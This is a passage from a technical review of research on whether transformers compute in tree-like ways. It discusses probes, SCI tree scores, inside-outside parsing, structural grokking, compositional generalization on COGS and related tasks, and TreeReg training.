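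This conclusion seems too strong, because the two methods measure different things. A probe tests whether the vectors contain enough information to work out the tree. The words of a COGS sentence largely determine its tree, so vectors that encode only each word's identity and position already give a powerful probe most of the information it needs. Parse match depends on which spans are sensitive to context. If an encoder's phrases became less dependent on context while its vectors still identified the words, parse match could rise, but the probe's F1 would stay flat.

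The timing on COGS fits this explanation. Murty and colleagues increased the learning rate gradually over the first 5,000 updates, so the probe's score levelled off before the encoder had trained at the full learning rate.

On M-PCFGSET, the probe's trees were worse than the recovered trees, which were worse than right-branching trees. Because the probe was trained on correct trees and still did worse than always branching right, it probably failed to learn the task. Its plateau may therefore reflect a limit of the probe rather than the encoder.

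Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, show how to check what a probe contributes. They trained probes to predict whether each pair of neighbouring words joins higher or lower in the tree than the previous pair. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A linear probe on the initial embeddings correctly predicted 61% of the real labels and 76% of the arbitrary ones. On the ninth layer, the figures were 80% and 60%. The later layers had clearly added syntactic information that the probe could not have supplied by memorizing words. Murty and colleagues report no such control, and their probe, a full transformer layer, is much more powerful.

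They also compared how gradually the two curves rise, using the Spearman correlation between each measure and the training step. This uses only the order of the values, so it measures how steady a rise is but not how large. Five checkpoints with F1 scores of 40, 41, 42, 43 and 44 have a correlation of 1, while scores of 20, 91, 90, 92 and 89 have a correlation of only 0.3, despite a far larger overall rise. The probe's correlation was significantly lower than that of parse match on both datasets, which confirms that the probe's curve levelled off but doesn't show that the probe missed anything.

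Still, a model can keep changing while a curve stays flat. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tracked how Pythia models, a family of open language models with public checkpoints, make verbs agree with their subjects. The models learned agreement early, but the parts of the network responsible for it kept changing after the behaviour stabilized. In the one-billion-parameter model, two attention heads controlled agreement at first, and a different head controlled it later. Similarly, in Murty and colleagues' 2023 study of late generalization, training loss was flat after about 10,000 steps while the models were still learning to generalize.

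### Training on masked words

A logical form reflects the structure of its sentence, so training on logical forms may itself make an encoder's computation more tree-like. To test this, Murty and colleagues trained encoders on only the inputs from COGS and GeoQuery, without the outputs. Much as in BERT's training, they hid 15% of the words and trained each encoder, with a small feed-forward network on top, to predict them.

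Parse match didn't improve for any of the five encoders. The paper appears to contradict itself on the tree score. Its text says that the score rose for all models on GeoQuery and for the two-layer model on COGS, three of the five in total, but the figure's caption says that only two became tree-structured.

Murty and colleagues conclude that transformers trained this way on little data don't learn tree-structured computations. That is an odd summary if three of the five tree scores rose. The result for parse match is clearer, but only COGS shows a contrast with the earlier training, because parse match hadn't clearly risen on GeoQuery with logical forms either. Murty and colleagues may also have treated the two sets of encoders differently. They say they tuned the threshold layer for the models with decoders, but don't mention tuning it for the masked-word encoders. Without tuning, parse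 match would probably have been lower.

### Inside-outside computation

Training a model to predict hidden words can reward parsing, but not necessarily parsing that produces a single tree. Suppose a probabilistic grammar generated the text. Its rules replace a symbol, such as "noun phrase", with either two other symbols or a word. Each rule has a probability, written P(A → B C) for a rule that replaces A with B and C. The best prediction for a hidden word, given all the other words, adds up the probabilities of every tree the sentence could have.

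Listing the trees would take far too long. The inside-outside algorithm gets the same sum by working on spans. The inside probability of A for words i to j is the probability that A expands into exactly those words:

inside(A, i, j) = Σ P(A → B C) × inside(B, i, k) × inside(C, k + 1, j),

where the sum runs over all symbols B and C and all split points k. The exact tree search described earlier has the same form, with a minimum over splits in place of the sum.

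The outside probability of A for the same span is the probability that the grammar generates the rest of the sentence with an A in the gap. The algorithm computes it from the whole sentence downwards. If A is the left part of a larger phrase B, for example, the contribution is the outside probability of B, times P(B → A C), times the inside probability of C. Multiplying a span's inside and outside probabilities gives the total probability of all trees in which A covers that span. For a hidden word, the weight of each candidate w is

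Σ over A of outside(A, i, i) × P(A → w).

Zhao and colleagues prove that no other method achieves a lower masked-word loss on text from such a grammar.

Zhao and colleagues then trained encoders of up to 12 layers to predict masked words in text generated from a grammar based on the Penn Treebank. This text follows English syntax but makes no sense, so a probe can't use meaning to guess the tree. In a model with 12 layers and 12 heads, a linear probe reached an F1 of 71.3, compared with less than 41 from the initial embeddings. Another probe predicted the algorithm's span probabilities, with a correlation of 0.93 for two-word spans and 0.77 for ten-word spans. So masked-word training can produce vectors with a good deal of syntactic information. This is compatible with the 2022 result because they used different text and measured what probes could extract, not which spans are processed independently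 of their context.

The evidence also doesn't show that these encoders run the algorithm step by step. Zhao and colleagues designed a transformer that approximates the algorithm with only 15 heads per layer, but their design needs about two layers per word, or 51 layers for a 25-word sentence.

### Why one tree may not be enough

Suppose that for *big dogs and cats*, the grammar gives probability 0.55 to the tree in which *big* describes both animals and 0.45 to the tree in which it describes only the dogs. *Dogs and cats* is then a phrase with probability 0.55, and *big dogs* is a phrase with probability 0.45. No tree can contain both, because they overlap. The most probable tree leaves out *big dogs*, but a model that sums over trees uses it almost as much as *dogs and cats*.

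This kind of uncertainty is common in Zhao and colleagues' synthetic text. Even the exact algorithm, given the full grammar, reaches an F1 of only 81.6 when recovering the trees that generated the sentences.

SCI has a further difficulty with such a model, because a span's inside probabilities depend only on the words within it, whether or not the span is likely to be a phrase. If the network had a separate vector for each span, containing only those probabilities, every span's SCI would be zero, and so would the tree score. If the network then added the outside probabilities, even the vectors of good phrases would depend on context. A network could therefore carry out a complete parsing algorithm and still get a low tree score.

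Real transformers are messier because they have vectors for words, which SCI adds up. In Zhao and colleagues' design, each word's vector stores inside probabilities for every span that starts or ends at that word, including spans that extend beyond the phrase under test. It isn't obvious what tree score this design would produce, and Zhao and colleagues didn't compute one.

### Learning to parse in stages

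Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, followed this kind of computation through training, using an artificial grammar. The grammar has three levels of rules and eight symbols at each level. Each symbol has two rules that replace it with a pair of symbols and 16 that replace it with a triple, all chosen at random when the grammar is built. Sentences have 8 to 27 words, and the grammar allows 1,872 tree shapes in total.

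GPT-2-style transformers, which read left to right, learned to predict the last word of a sentence from all the others. Half of the rule applications in the training sentences produced pairs and half produced triples. The test sentences contained only triples, as did about one in 8,000 training sentences.

The loss fell in stages, with long plateaus in between. Parley derived approximate formulas for the loss at the plateaus, and the table converts these losses into the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty. The training steps in the table are those of the checkpoints Parley examined.

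| Stage | Training step | What the model can use | Equivalent number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1,024 | The two words before the last | 3.4 |
| 1b | 16,384 | Those words, and that the final phrase is a triple | 2.0 |
| 2 | 262,144 | Two levels of rules | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2,097,152 | All three levels | 1.3 |

In stage 1a, the model cannot determine whether the last three words form a triple or the last two form a pair that follows another phrase. By stage 1b, it detects that the three words before the last three form a phrase, which almost always means that the last three do too.

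Parley checked this with linear probes that read the grammar's hidden symbols from the vector at the end of each phrase. In 27-word sentences, the symbol for words 22 to 24 became readable at stage 1b, the symbol for words 19 to 21 at stage 2, and the symbol for words 1 to 9 at stage 3. Evidently, a probe can track structure as it gradually emerges if the probe is simple and reads only one vector. The early plateau in the 2022 comparison therefore isn't a weakness of probing in general.

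Different layers also did different parts of the work. In transformers with 6 and 12 layers, the symbol for words 1 to 9 was readable from the middle layer onwards, and the second half of the network gradually improved the prediction of the last word. Parley interprets the two halves as the inside and outside passes. The outside pass is necessary because some neighbouring words match a rule by accident, and only the rest of the sentence shows that they aren't a phrase. When all training sentences had the same tree, three layers were enough, one per level of rules. When the trees varied, Parley couldn't get a three-layer transformer to reach the optimal loss, even after about ten million steps.

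This experiment doesn't support the objection about competing trees. With Parley's settings, a complete sentence almost always has only one tree, so the ambiguity is local and goes away once the model has learned all the rules. A tree projection would still describe the model poorly, because the projected tree has to be binary. A 27-word test sentence has 12 phrases, not counting single words and the whole sentence. Any binary tree over it has 25 groups of words by the same count, so at least 13 of them wouldn't be phrases in the grammar. Murty and colleagues also compute SCI from the final layer, and in these models the middle layer would be a better place to look for phrases.

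### Large pretrained models

No study seems to have published tree scores for a large pretrained model, during or after training. The closest results come from Li and Lu, who used a measure similar to SCI of how much vectors change when the surrounding sentence changes. Besides BERT, they tested the larger of two RoBERTa models, which reached an F1 of 48.8 on the Penn Treebank, 9 points above right-branching trees. A multilingual BERT averaged 45.8 over eight other languages. The best layers were usually late but not the last, such as layer 21 of 24 in the larger RoBERTa. Li and Lu examined only finished models, so their results don't show when the structure appeared.

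*On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) measures how far a sentence's vector moves when its syntax changes, using checkpoints from the training of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The distance increased steadily throughout, whereas most of the improvement in predicting text came early. But this is a Euclidean distance, so it would also increase if all the vectors grew longer. *StructLens* (2026) builds trees by linking tokens according to the relationships between their vectors. It finds that the middle layers of pretrained models differ from the others in how often connected groups of tokens form unbroken spans. These trees have a token at every node, so they describe links between words and don't test whether a phrase is independent of its context.

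Researchers could use Pythia's public checkpoints to plot a pretrained model's tree score over training. However, these models process text from left to right, so spans at the start of a sentence always have an SCI of zero, and researchers would need to solve this problem first.

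## Testing whether tree scores predict generalization

Murty and colleagues expect more tree-like models to do better on new combinations of familiar parts, because a model whose vector for *red apples* depends heavily on the surrounding words may mishandle the phrase in a sentence unlike those in its training data. They connect this to research on domain shift, where features that stay the same across several sources of training data often work on a new source.

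The argument is strongest for familiar phrases in new contexts. It is weaker for new phrases because of the lookup-table problem, since a low SCI doesn't imply that the model has a reusable rule for combining words. The prediction therefore needs testing.

### Correlations across checkpoints

Murty and colleagues trained four-layer encoders on COGS and GeoQuery, with five random seeds for each. They saved checkpoints at the same intervals as before, which gave about 500 per dataset. For each checkpoint, they measured the tree score, parse match, in-domain accuracy and accuracy on the test set of new combinations. They then computed the Spearman correlation between accuracy on new combinations and each of the other three measures.

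All the correlations were positive (p < 10⁻³). On both datasets, the tree score and parse match correlated better with accuracy on new combinations than in-domain accuracy did. Murty and colleagues left out M-PCFGSET because in-domain accuracy predicted generalization perfectly there, so no other measure could have predicted it better.

*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) points out that only three of the 21 kinds of test item in COGS require phrases to fit together in new ways. The others mostly put familiar words in new roles. The correlations use accuracy over the whole test set, so they may largely reflect progress on items that a model could solve by filling in fixed templates.

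### Quantities that rise together

Murty and colleagues say the positive correlations are unsurprising, because accuracy of both kinds tends to improve during training, and on COGS so do the tree score and parse match. What they consider crucial is that the tree measures have the higher correlations. But a shared upward trend can produce that difference as well, as this invented example shows:

| Checkpoint | In-domain accuracy | Tree score | Accuracy on new combinations |
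|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 0.10 | 2% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 0.14 | 5% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0.17 | 9% |
| 4 | 99.1% | 0.19 | 12% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 0.21 | 15% |
| 6 | 99.0% | 0.22 | 17% |
| 7 | 99.2% | 0.23 | 19% |
| 8 | 98.9% | 0.24 | 20% |

The tree score has a correlation of 1 with accuracy on new combinations, compared with 0.33 for in-domain accuracy. But the checkpoint number also has a correlation of 1. In-domain accuracy correlates weakly because it reaches its ceiling at the third checkpoint and then varies at random, so any quantity that keeps rising during training would correlate better.

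Something similar could easily happen on COGS, where in-domain accuracy is usually close to 100%. With 3,000 validation sentences, an accuracy of 99% has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so many of the differences between late checkpoints would be noise. Validation loss would be a fairer baseline for the tree scores, since it can keep changing after accuracy levels off.

The obvious control is the training step itself. If x is the tree score, y is accuracy on new combinations and t is the training step, the correlation between x and y that remains after accounting for t is

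(r_xy − r_xt r_yt) / √((1 − r_xt²)(1 − r_yt²)),

where r_xy is the correlation between x and y, and so on. Suppose r_xy is 0.8. If x and y each have a correlation of 0.9 with the training step, the remaining correlation is −0.05, and the tree score tells us almost nothing that the step doesn't. If those correlations are only 0.5, it is 0.73. Murty and colleagues don't report this control for generalization.

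The p-values test whether each correlation differs from zero, not whether one is larger than another. Neighbouring checkpoints of a run are also very similar, so 500 of them contain far less information than 500 separately trained models. Each dataset has only five independent runs. Even if the tree score predicted generalization better than in-domain accuracy in all five, a sign test would give a two-sided p-value of 0.06.

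The GeoQuery result is harder to attribute to a shared rise. The four-layer GeoQuery encoder was the only one of the original eight whose tree score didn't rise during training, yet in this study its tree score correlated positively with accuracy on new combinations. Murty and colleagues don't explain this. Both quantities might have risen early and fallen later as the model overfit its 434 training questions, or the correlation might come from differences between the five runs. The tree score might also have closely followed changes in generalization, which would be the best evidence in the study. Plotting both quantities for each run would help distinguish these explanations.

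In-domain accuracy, the competing measure, is also noisy on GeoQuery. The in-domain validation set has 109 questions, so a single answer changes the accuracy by 0.9 points. Such random error usually lowers a correlation, which puts in-domain accuracy at a disadvantage.

### Choosing among checkpoints

Researchers choosing which model checkpoint to keep often have no test set of new combinations. In that case, Murty and colleagues propose comparing checkpoints with similar in-domain accuracy and choosing the one with the highest tree score, or the highest parse match if reference trees are available.

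They don't test this rule directly. Their correlations include early checkpoints with low in-domain accuracy, which the rule would exclude. A direct test would use the rule to select a checkpoint in each run and compare its accuracy on new combinations with that of the other candidates.

The rule should also have to beat the simpler policy of keeping the last checkpoint, since both choose checkpoint 8 in the example above. Longer training often helps anyway. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained their models for 500 epochs without early stopping because earlier research had found that continued training improves compositional generalization.

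The tree score might be more useful for choosing among separate runs, since accuracy varied between Kim and Linzen's runs with a standard deviation (SD) of 6–8 points. If accuracies and tree scores are roughly normally distributed, picking the run with the highest tree score out of five improves accuracy by about 1.16 × r × SD on average compared with picking one at random, where r is the correlation between tree score and accuracy across runs. With an r of 0.5 and an SD of 7 points, the improvement is about 4 points.

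We don't know r, and five runs are too few to estimate it well. Even if the tree score ranked all five final models correctly, the two-sided p-value would be 0.017. Swapping two adjacent models in the ranking would raise it to 0.083.

### Generalization long after in-domain accuracy levels off

Murty and colleagues (2023) compared models of different depths, so their comparison doesn't rely on checkpoints of a single architecture. They trained language models with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 layers for 300,000 steps, with ten seeds per depth, on two tasks whose training examples fit more than one rule.

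In the question-formation task, a model turns statements into questions. It can turn *The dog has barked* into *Has the dog barked?* by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Only the second rule works for *The dog that can swim has barked*, which should become *Has the dog that can swim barked?* A model that moves the first auxiliary would start with *Can*, so Murty and colleagues score the first word of the question.

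In the tense-inflection task, a model puts verbs into the required tense. It could make the verb agree with its subject, which is the hierarchical rule, or with the nearest noun. For *The dog near the cats barked*, the hierarchical rule gives the correct present tense, *barks*, and the nearest-noun rule gives *bark*. Each task has 100,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples for which only the hierarchical rule gives the correct answer.

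In-domain accuracy levelled off early, but accuracy on the test examples kept rising for much longer. At the best depth, stopping training based on in-domain validation accuracy would have left average test accuracy under 40% on question formation and under 50% on tense inflection. By the end of training, these figures were a little under 90% and 80%, respectively. Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking, after earlier work on "grokking", in which small networks learned to generalize on arithmetic-like tasks long after fitting their training data. They found the same delay on a third task, which involved matching nested brackets.

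Most seeds at intermediate depths eventually passed 80% test accuracy, while very shallow and very deep models did so rarely or never. Murty and colleagues looked for an internal property that would identify the best depth. They tried the size of the weights (L2 norm divided by the number of layers), attention sparsity (which is high when each word's attention concentrates on a few others), and the tree score.

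Weight size and attention sparsity grew in every model, whether or not it generalized. According to the paper's introduction, both increase with depth, but according to its results section, shallow models had the largest weights and the sparsest attention. On both tasks, the tree score was highest at the intermediate depth that generalized best, which neither description of the other two measures would identify.

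That comparison includes only three depths per task: the shallowest, the best, and the deepest at which at least one seed generalized. A property unrelated to generalization would peak at the best of three depths a third of the time, and would do so on both tasks a ninth of the time. If three such properties were tested and were independent of each other, the chance that at least one would peak there on both tasks is about 30%. Plotting all five depths would have been a stronger test.

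The problem of scale also returns when comparing tree scores across models of different depths. These models process text from left to right, which makes SCI uninformative for spans at the start of a sentence. The recovered trees were close to the reference trees, so the search didn't just return left-branching trees. But differences in the score could still partly reflect how much each model uses earlier words.

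### Nearly correct trees in models that fail

Every model that Murty and colleagues analysed this way, including those that never learned the hierarchical rule, developed trees close to the reference trees. These trees were as close to the reference trees as right-branching trees were, and sometimes closer. The models that generalized best followed their own trees more closely than the others did, as measured by the tree score.

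This seems to conflict with the checkpoint study, where parse match predicted generalization better than in-domain accuracy did. Both results can hold if parse match rises during training in nearly all models. It would then correlate with generalization in any run where generalization also rises, but it wouldn't necessarily distinguish models that will generalize from those that won't. The tree score also rose in all the models in the 2023 study, including those that failed to generalize, so a rising tree score in a single run isn't a reliable sign that the model will generalize.

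The most useful comparison would be between seeds at the same depth. If some seeds pass 80% and others don't, a difference in their tree scores can't come from the architecture, the data or the length of training. Murty and colleagues used ten seeds at each of five depths but don't report the tree score by seed.

A tree score that rises well before test accuracy would let researchers predict generalization and decide whether to continue an expensive training run. Murty and colleagues describe the two as rising at the same time. This supports a link between them, but it makes the score of little use for predicting generalization, because the score rises only once generalization has begun.

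### Explanations based on training data

Much of the recent work on compositional generalization looks at the data instead of the model. Moisio and colleagues argue that transformers fail on new structures largely because the training sets contain few kinds of structure. They count the grammatical rules that can build each type of phrase, and call this number type diversity. For instance, *a cat* and *the mice* come from the same rule, which joins a determiner to a noun, while *a cat on a mat* comes from another.

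They created versions of COGS with more varied grammar, including adjectives, plurals and additional tenses. Adding more ways to build noun phrases helped models handle subjects such as *the pizza in the oven* when such phrases had appeared only as objects in training. They also generated over a hundred variants of SCAN, which pairs commands such as *look opposite left twice* with sequences of actions. Type diversity correlated about equally well with generalization to new uses of words and to new structures.

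The relationship between the training and test sets can matter just as much. In the string-operation experiments described earlier, Pruthi and colleagues varied the share of test sequences that had the same overall effect as some training sequence. Models trained only on final outputs scored 4% when no test sequence had such a counterpart and 70% when all did. Accuracy also fell steadily as the positions of the operations in the test set differed more from those in training. Validation accuracy was 90–100% when the training sequences were applied to new strings, so in-domain accuracy would have given little warning of these failures.

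*The Coverage Principle* (2025) studies tasks that chain two steps, where the result of one lookup becomes the input to another. The training data needed for generalization grows at least as fast as the square of the number of symbols, and making the model 20 times larger doesn't reduce it. When one input affects the output through several routes, transformers learn intermediate representations that depend on context, and they perform worse. These results give some independent support to the idea behind SCI, although the experiments don't involve tree scores.

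These findings are consistent with the checkpoint study. All the checkpoints for a dataset share the same training and test data, so type diversity and similar measures are constant and can't explain why some checkpoints generalize better than others. Data could also affect generalization through tree-likeness, if more varied sentences push a model to process phrases independently of their context. Computing tree scores for models trained on Moisio and colleagues' datasets would test this. If type diversity still predicted accuracy just as well among models with the same tree score, it would have to affect accuracy in some way other than through tree-likeness.

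### Syntactic features and shortcuts

Kumon and Yanaka studied how transformers use syntax when they generalize. They trained small encoder–decoder models either to translate English into Japanese or to produce logical forms. In training, phrases such as *on the table* modified only direct objects. In the tests, such phrases modified indirect objects, as in *The friend gave the girl in the room a hat*, or subjects, as in *The friend in the room broke a cup*.

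They also searched each trained model for a subnetwork that generalized better than the whole, by learning which parts to switch off. The table shows average accuracy over three runs:

| Task | New position of the phrase | Whole model | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Translation | Subject | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Logical forms | Indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% |
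| Logical forms | Subject | 0.1% | 12.4% |

The whole models were at least 99.8% accurate in-domain, but the translation models scored 47% in one test and zero in the other. A single tree score per model can't predict both results, so researchers would need to compute the score separately for the constructions in each test, or at least for the phrases that appear in a new position.

To find out what the models relied on, Kumon and Yanaka erased information about phrase boundaries or grammatical dependencies from every layer and measured accuracy again. Both the whole models and the subnetworks used this information. But the subnetworks also used a method that didn't depend on it, which they had acquired early in training. Better generalization therefore doesn't have to come from more compositional processing. (The evidence has limits, because the erasure removes only what a linear classifier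 can detect, and the search for subnetworks used examples of the new combinations.)

Failures may also come from the decoder. Kumon and Yanaka cite an earlier probing study by Yao and Koller, which found that encoders contained the linguistic knowledge their tasks required but that the decoders didn't use it. The tree scores in the checkpoint study describe only the encoder. Two models with equally tree-like encoders could therefore differ widely in accuracy, and an encoder could become more tree-like without improving the output.

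### Limits that apply to every transformer

*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) claims that no pure transformer can learn to generalize to structures of unlimited depth. The argument uses nested sentences made from *and*, *or*, *not*, *true* and *false*, such as *either both true and false or true*. Deciding whether an arbitrarily nested sentence of this kind is true is among the hardest problems in the class NC¹, where the number of successive steps can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Transformers with a fixed number of layers belong to the class TC⁰, where the number of steps is constant.

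Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ doesn't contain all of NC¹, though nobody has proved it. If they're right, a fixed-depth transformer can't evaluate every nested sentence correctly. Writing out intermediate steps can let the model compute more, but Wei uses another 2026 result to argue that it still couldn't *learn* to generalize to all lengths.

A tree-structured network has no such limit, because it applies its composition function as many times as the tree requires. So if Wei is right, a transformer that resembles such a network on short sentences must fail to match it on some deeper ones. A high tree score on sentences like those in training would then not guarantee success at unlimited depth.

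However, the theorem doesn't help predict which of two ordinary models will do better. It applies equally to every transformer with a fixed number of layers, and tests contain only finite depths. Wei notes that SLOG, an extension of COGS, tests nesting between 3 and 12 levels deep. A large enough transformer could in principle handle all of these depths. The theorem also doesn't explain why ten-layer models did worse than shallower ones in the 2023 study, since extra layers allow more steps of computation.

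### Whether the tree score adds to these predictors

Moisio and colleagues cite tree projections as evidence that transformers can have compositional representations. They add that other studies show such representations are necessary but not sufficient for compositional behaviour. The 2023 study gives some support to the claim that they are not sufficient, as models with nearly correct trees still failed. The lookup-table problem may be one reason.

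Whether a model needs compositional representations to generalize depends on the test. Pruthi and colleagues' models got many new sequences right by exploiting their equivalence to ones they had already seen, and Kumon and Yanaka's subnetworks got some of their gains from methods that didn't use syntax. If shortcuts like these work on a test, a tree score may predict accuracy poorly even if it measures tree-likeness well.

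No published study seems to have checked whether the tree score improves predictions of generalization once the training step, validation loss and type diversity are known. The fitting error that An and Du propose as a structural measure of hidden representations could be tested in the same way. Nandi and colleagues train models to be more tree-like, which addresses the separate question of whether tree structure causes better generalization.

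A good test of prediction would be to train perhaps twenty seeds on each of several datasets that differ in type diversity. Researchers could fit one model that predicts generalization from type diversity and validation loss, and another that also uses the tree score, then compare their errors on held-out runs. They should do this separately for new words and new structures, and include the ratio of the tree score to the random average in case the scale of the distances varies. Type diversity would probably explain much of the difference in generalization between datasets, but it is constant across the seeds for one dataset, so the tree score has the best chance of improving predictions there.

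## Making a model more tree-like to test for cause

A correlation between tree scores and generalization can't show that one causes the other, because something else, such as longer training, may raise both. To test for cause, researchers can train two sets of models with the same architecture, data and number of steps, and push only one set towards tree-structured computation. If that set generalizes better, the push caused the improvement. However, it is hard to make a model more tree-like without also giving it something else that helps.

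### Training on the tree score itself

One option is to add a version of the tree score to the training objective, as Little and Ravoson did in their GPT-2 experiments. For each span, their extra loss compares the best split with a random one, and it falls to zero once the best split is better by 0.1. The loss doesn't use a parser, so the model can satisfy it with any tree.

With a weight of 10, this loss raised the tree score sharply, but the model stopped learning to predict words. Its best result on BLiMP was 54%, compared with 69% for the baseline. BLiMP tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair of nearly identical ones, so guessing scores 50%. With a weight of 0.1, the extra loss was too small to matter. Starting with a weight of 0.1 and later switching to 2 also gave worse results than the baseline.

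A high tree score therefore doesn't guarantee good syntax, but this result is weak evidence about tree-likeness. Besides cutting sentences short, Little and Ravoson computed the extra loss on at most 50 sentences at a time and stopped runs when performance began to fall. The model could also have reduced the extra loss without processing phrases any differently, just by enlarging all the distances, because the gap between the best split and a random one would grow with them.

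### How TreeReg works

Nandi and colleagues take the trees from a parser instead. Their method, TreeReg (tree regularization), trains a left-to-right language model to follow those trees. It uses the score for left-to-right models described earlier, which they call the span contextual independence score (SCIN). SCIN(i, j) is high when the hidden state at the end of the span from word i to word j is perpendicular to the states just before and just after the span.

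(The paper describes scaling each head's output to length one and then joining the outputs. With two heads, each term of the score would then equal √2 whatever the vectors were, so the code presumably scales the joined vector.)

| | SCI | SCIN |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | A span's vector with and without the outside words | The state at the end of a span with the states just before and just after the span |
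| Extra runs of the model | One masked run per span | None |
| Part of the model | Final layer, all heads | One layer, chosen heads |
| Value for a good constituent | Low | High |

Gradient descent could optimize either score, since both are differentiable, but SCI would require masked runs at every update.

To turn SCIN into a loss, Nandi and colleagues first score every way of splitting a constituent that runs from word i to word j. A split after word q scores

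s(i, q, j) = SCIN(i, q) + SCIN(q + 1, j).

If the parser's tree splits the constituent after word p, its loss is

ℓ(i, j) = log Σ_q exp s(i, q, j) − s(i, p, j).

The loss is the usual cross-entropy for a classifier trained to pick the parser's split. Suppose the three splits of *red apples are delicious* score 1.0, 1.6 and 1.0, and the parser splits the sentence in the middle. The classifier gives that split a probability of 48%, so the loss is 0.74. Nothing precedes or follows the whole sentence, so the middle split's score depends only on the angles between the state at *apples* and the states at *are* and *delicious*. Training pushes those angles towards 90 degrees. Two-word phrases add nothing to the loss because they can split in only one way.

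The full objective is the ordinary word-prediction loss plus the sum of ℓ over all the constituents in the parser's tree, usually with equal weight. Applying the extra loss to a quarter of the heads at every tenth update makes training take about 25% longer, not counting the time to parse the text. The finished model has the same architecture as an ordinary one and needs no parser.

### Small models that must choose a rule

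Nandi and colleagues first tested TreeReg on question formation and tense inflection, the two tasks in which Murty and colleagues had observed structural grokking. They trained four-layer models for 500,000 steps with four random seeds, and applied the extra loss to two of the eight heads in layer 2.

| Task | Training | Average test accuracy | Best run | Step at which accuracy levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
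| Tense inflection | Ordinary | 47.2% | 71.1% | 427,000 |
| Tense inflection | TreeReg | 90.4% | 98.3% | 391,000 |
| Question formation | Ordinary | 42.1% | 66.9% | 460,000 |
| Question formation | TreeReg | 99.6% | 100.0% | 43,000 |

The reported averages and spreads imply that every TreeReg run beat every ordinary run on both tasks. With four runs of each kind, a separation this complete has a two-sided p-value of 0.03 per task, so TreeReg changed what these models learned.

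The gain in speed is less general. Models learned question formation more than ten times sooner, but tense inflection only slightly sooner.

The baseline also makes the gains in accuracy look larger than they might against a stronger one. Ordinary models of the best depth did much better than this baseline in the 2023 study of structural grokking, and TreeReg beats those models by only a little more than 10 points on each task.

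### Larger language models

The next experiments used ordinary text. Besides BLiMP, Nandi and colleagues used SyntaxGym, which tests six kinds of syntactic phenomenon by checking whether a model assigns lower probability to particular words where the grammar makes them unexpected. They also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is in effect choosing between, so lower is better. They used the Penn Treebank as unfamiliar text.

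| Model and training text | Training | BLiMP | SyntaxGym | Perplexity, familiar text | Perplexity, Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, news | Ordinary | 72.2 | 71.9 | 21.6 | 49.1 |
| | TreeReg | 74.8 | 80.0 | 22.3 | 44.6 |
| 12 layers, Wikipedia | Ordinary | 71.0 | 69.4 | 17.5 | 331.5 |
| | TreeReg | 72.5 | 73.7 | 17.8 | 411.1 |
| 12 layers, Wikipedia and some news | Ordinary | 71.5 | 67.2 | 18.3 | 53.2 |
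| | TreeReg | 74.1 | 76.7 | 19.7 | 50.8 |
| Sheared Llama (1.3 billion parameters), trained further on news | Ordinary | 80.7 | 83.9 | 9.24 | 15.2 |
| | TreeReg | 81.9 | 85.5 | 9.41 | 14.3 |

TreeReg improved both syntax scores in all four settings but slightly raised perplexity on familiar text. Perplexity on the Penn Treebank fell in three settings but rose by 24% in the fourth, where the model learned to predict only Wikipedia text while its trees came from news. A model can therefore improve on syntax tests while getting worse at predicting unfamiliar text. Nandi and colleagues suspect that this model's hidden states for news text were too poorly trained for TreeReg to shape them usefully.

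The 8.1-point gain on SyntaxGym in the first setting is probably somewhat too high. Nandi and colleagues tried 21 combinations of layer and number of heads, and the published one had the best SyntaxGym score and the best Penn Treebank perplexity. Nearly every other combination also beat the ordinary model, so the choice of settings can't explain the whole gain. They don't report how much these results vary between seeds.

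The gains were smallest for Sheared Llama, which had already learned from far more text. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, found a similar pattern with a different method. They wrote parser trees into the training text as brackets, so the model predicted the brackets along with the words. This raised the BLiMP score by 10.5 points for a model with 500 million parameters trained on about 0.8 billion tokens of news text, and by 2.1 points for a model with a billion parameters trained on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The model size and the amount and kind of text all differed, but trees seem to help less when a model has plenty of text to learn from.

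In the billion-parameter experiment, one version with brackets also improved average accuracy on 11 general benchmarks, from 53.2% to 55.9%. Inserting meaningless pause tokens instead of brackets gave 55.8%, so that gain probably came from the extra computation. TreeReg adds no tokens, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

### Resisting shortcuts in inference

Nandi and colleagues also fine-tuned Sheared Llama on MultiNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. TreeReg raised accuracy on MultiNLI's own test sets from about 66% to 68%.

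The difference was much larger on MoNLI, which tests inferences such as the one from *The man does not own a mammal* to *The man does not own a dog*. Accuracy fell from 50.3% before fine-tuning to 1.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 43.5% with TreeReg. On MED, a related test, it fell from 50% to 43.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and to 45.8% with TreeReg.

A score of 1.9% is too low to come from guessing on questions like these, so the model must have learned something that is almost always wrong on this test, such as a shortcut that ignores negation. TreeReg largely prevented this, but the resulting model still did worse than the one that had never seen MultiNLI. The result is evidence that TreeReg helps a model resist a bad shortcut, but it doesn't show that the model can reason about negation.

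### Whether the trained models are more tree-like

Nandi and colleagues show that TreeReg changed the heads it was applied to, though they don't report tree scores for their trained models. On the Penn Treebank, the 16-layer TreeReg model had an average SCIN of 1.29 for constituents and 0.98 for other spans, compared with 0.66 and 0.65 for the ordinary model. Trees recovered from the chosen heads had an F1 of 88.4 against the Treebank's trees.

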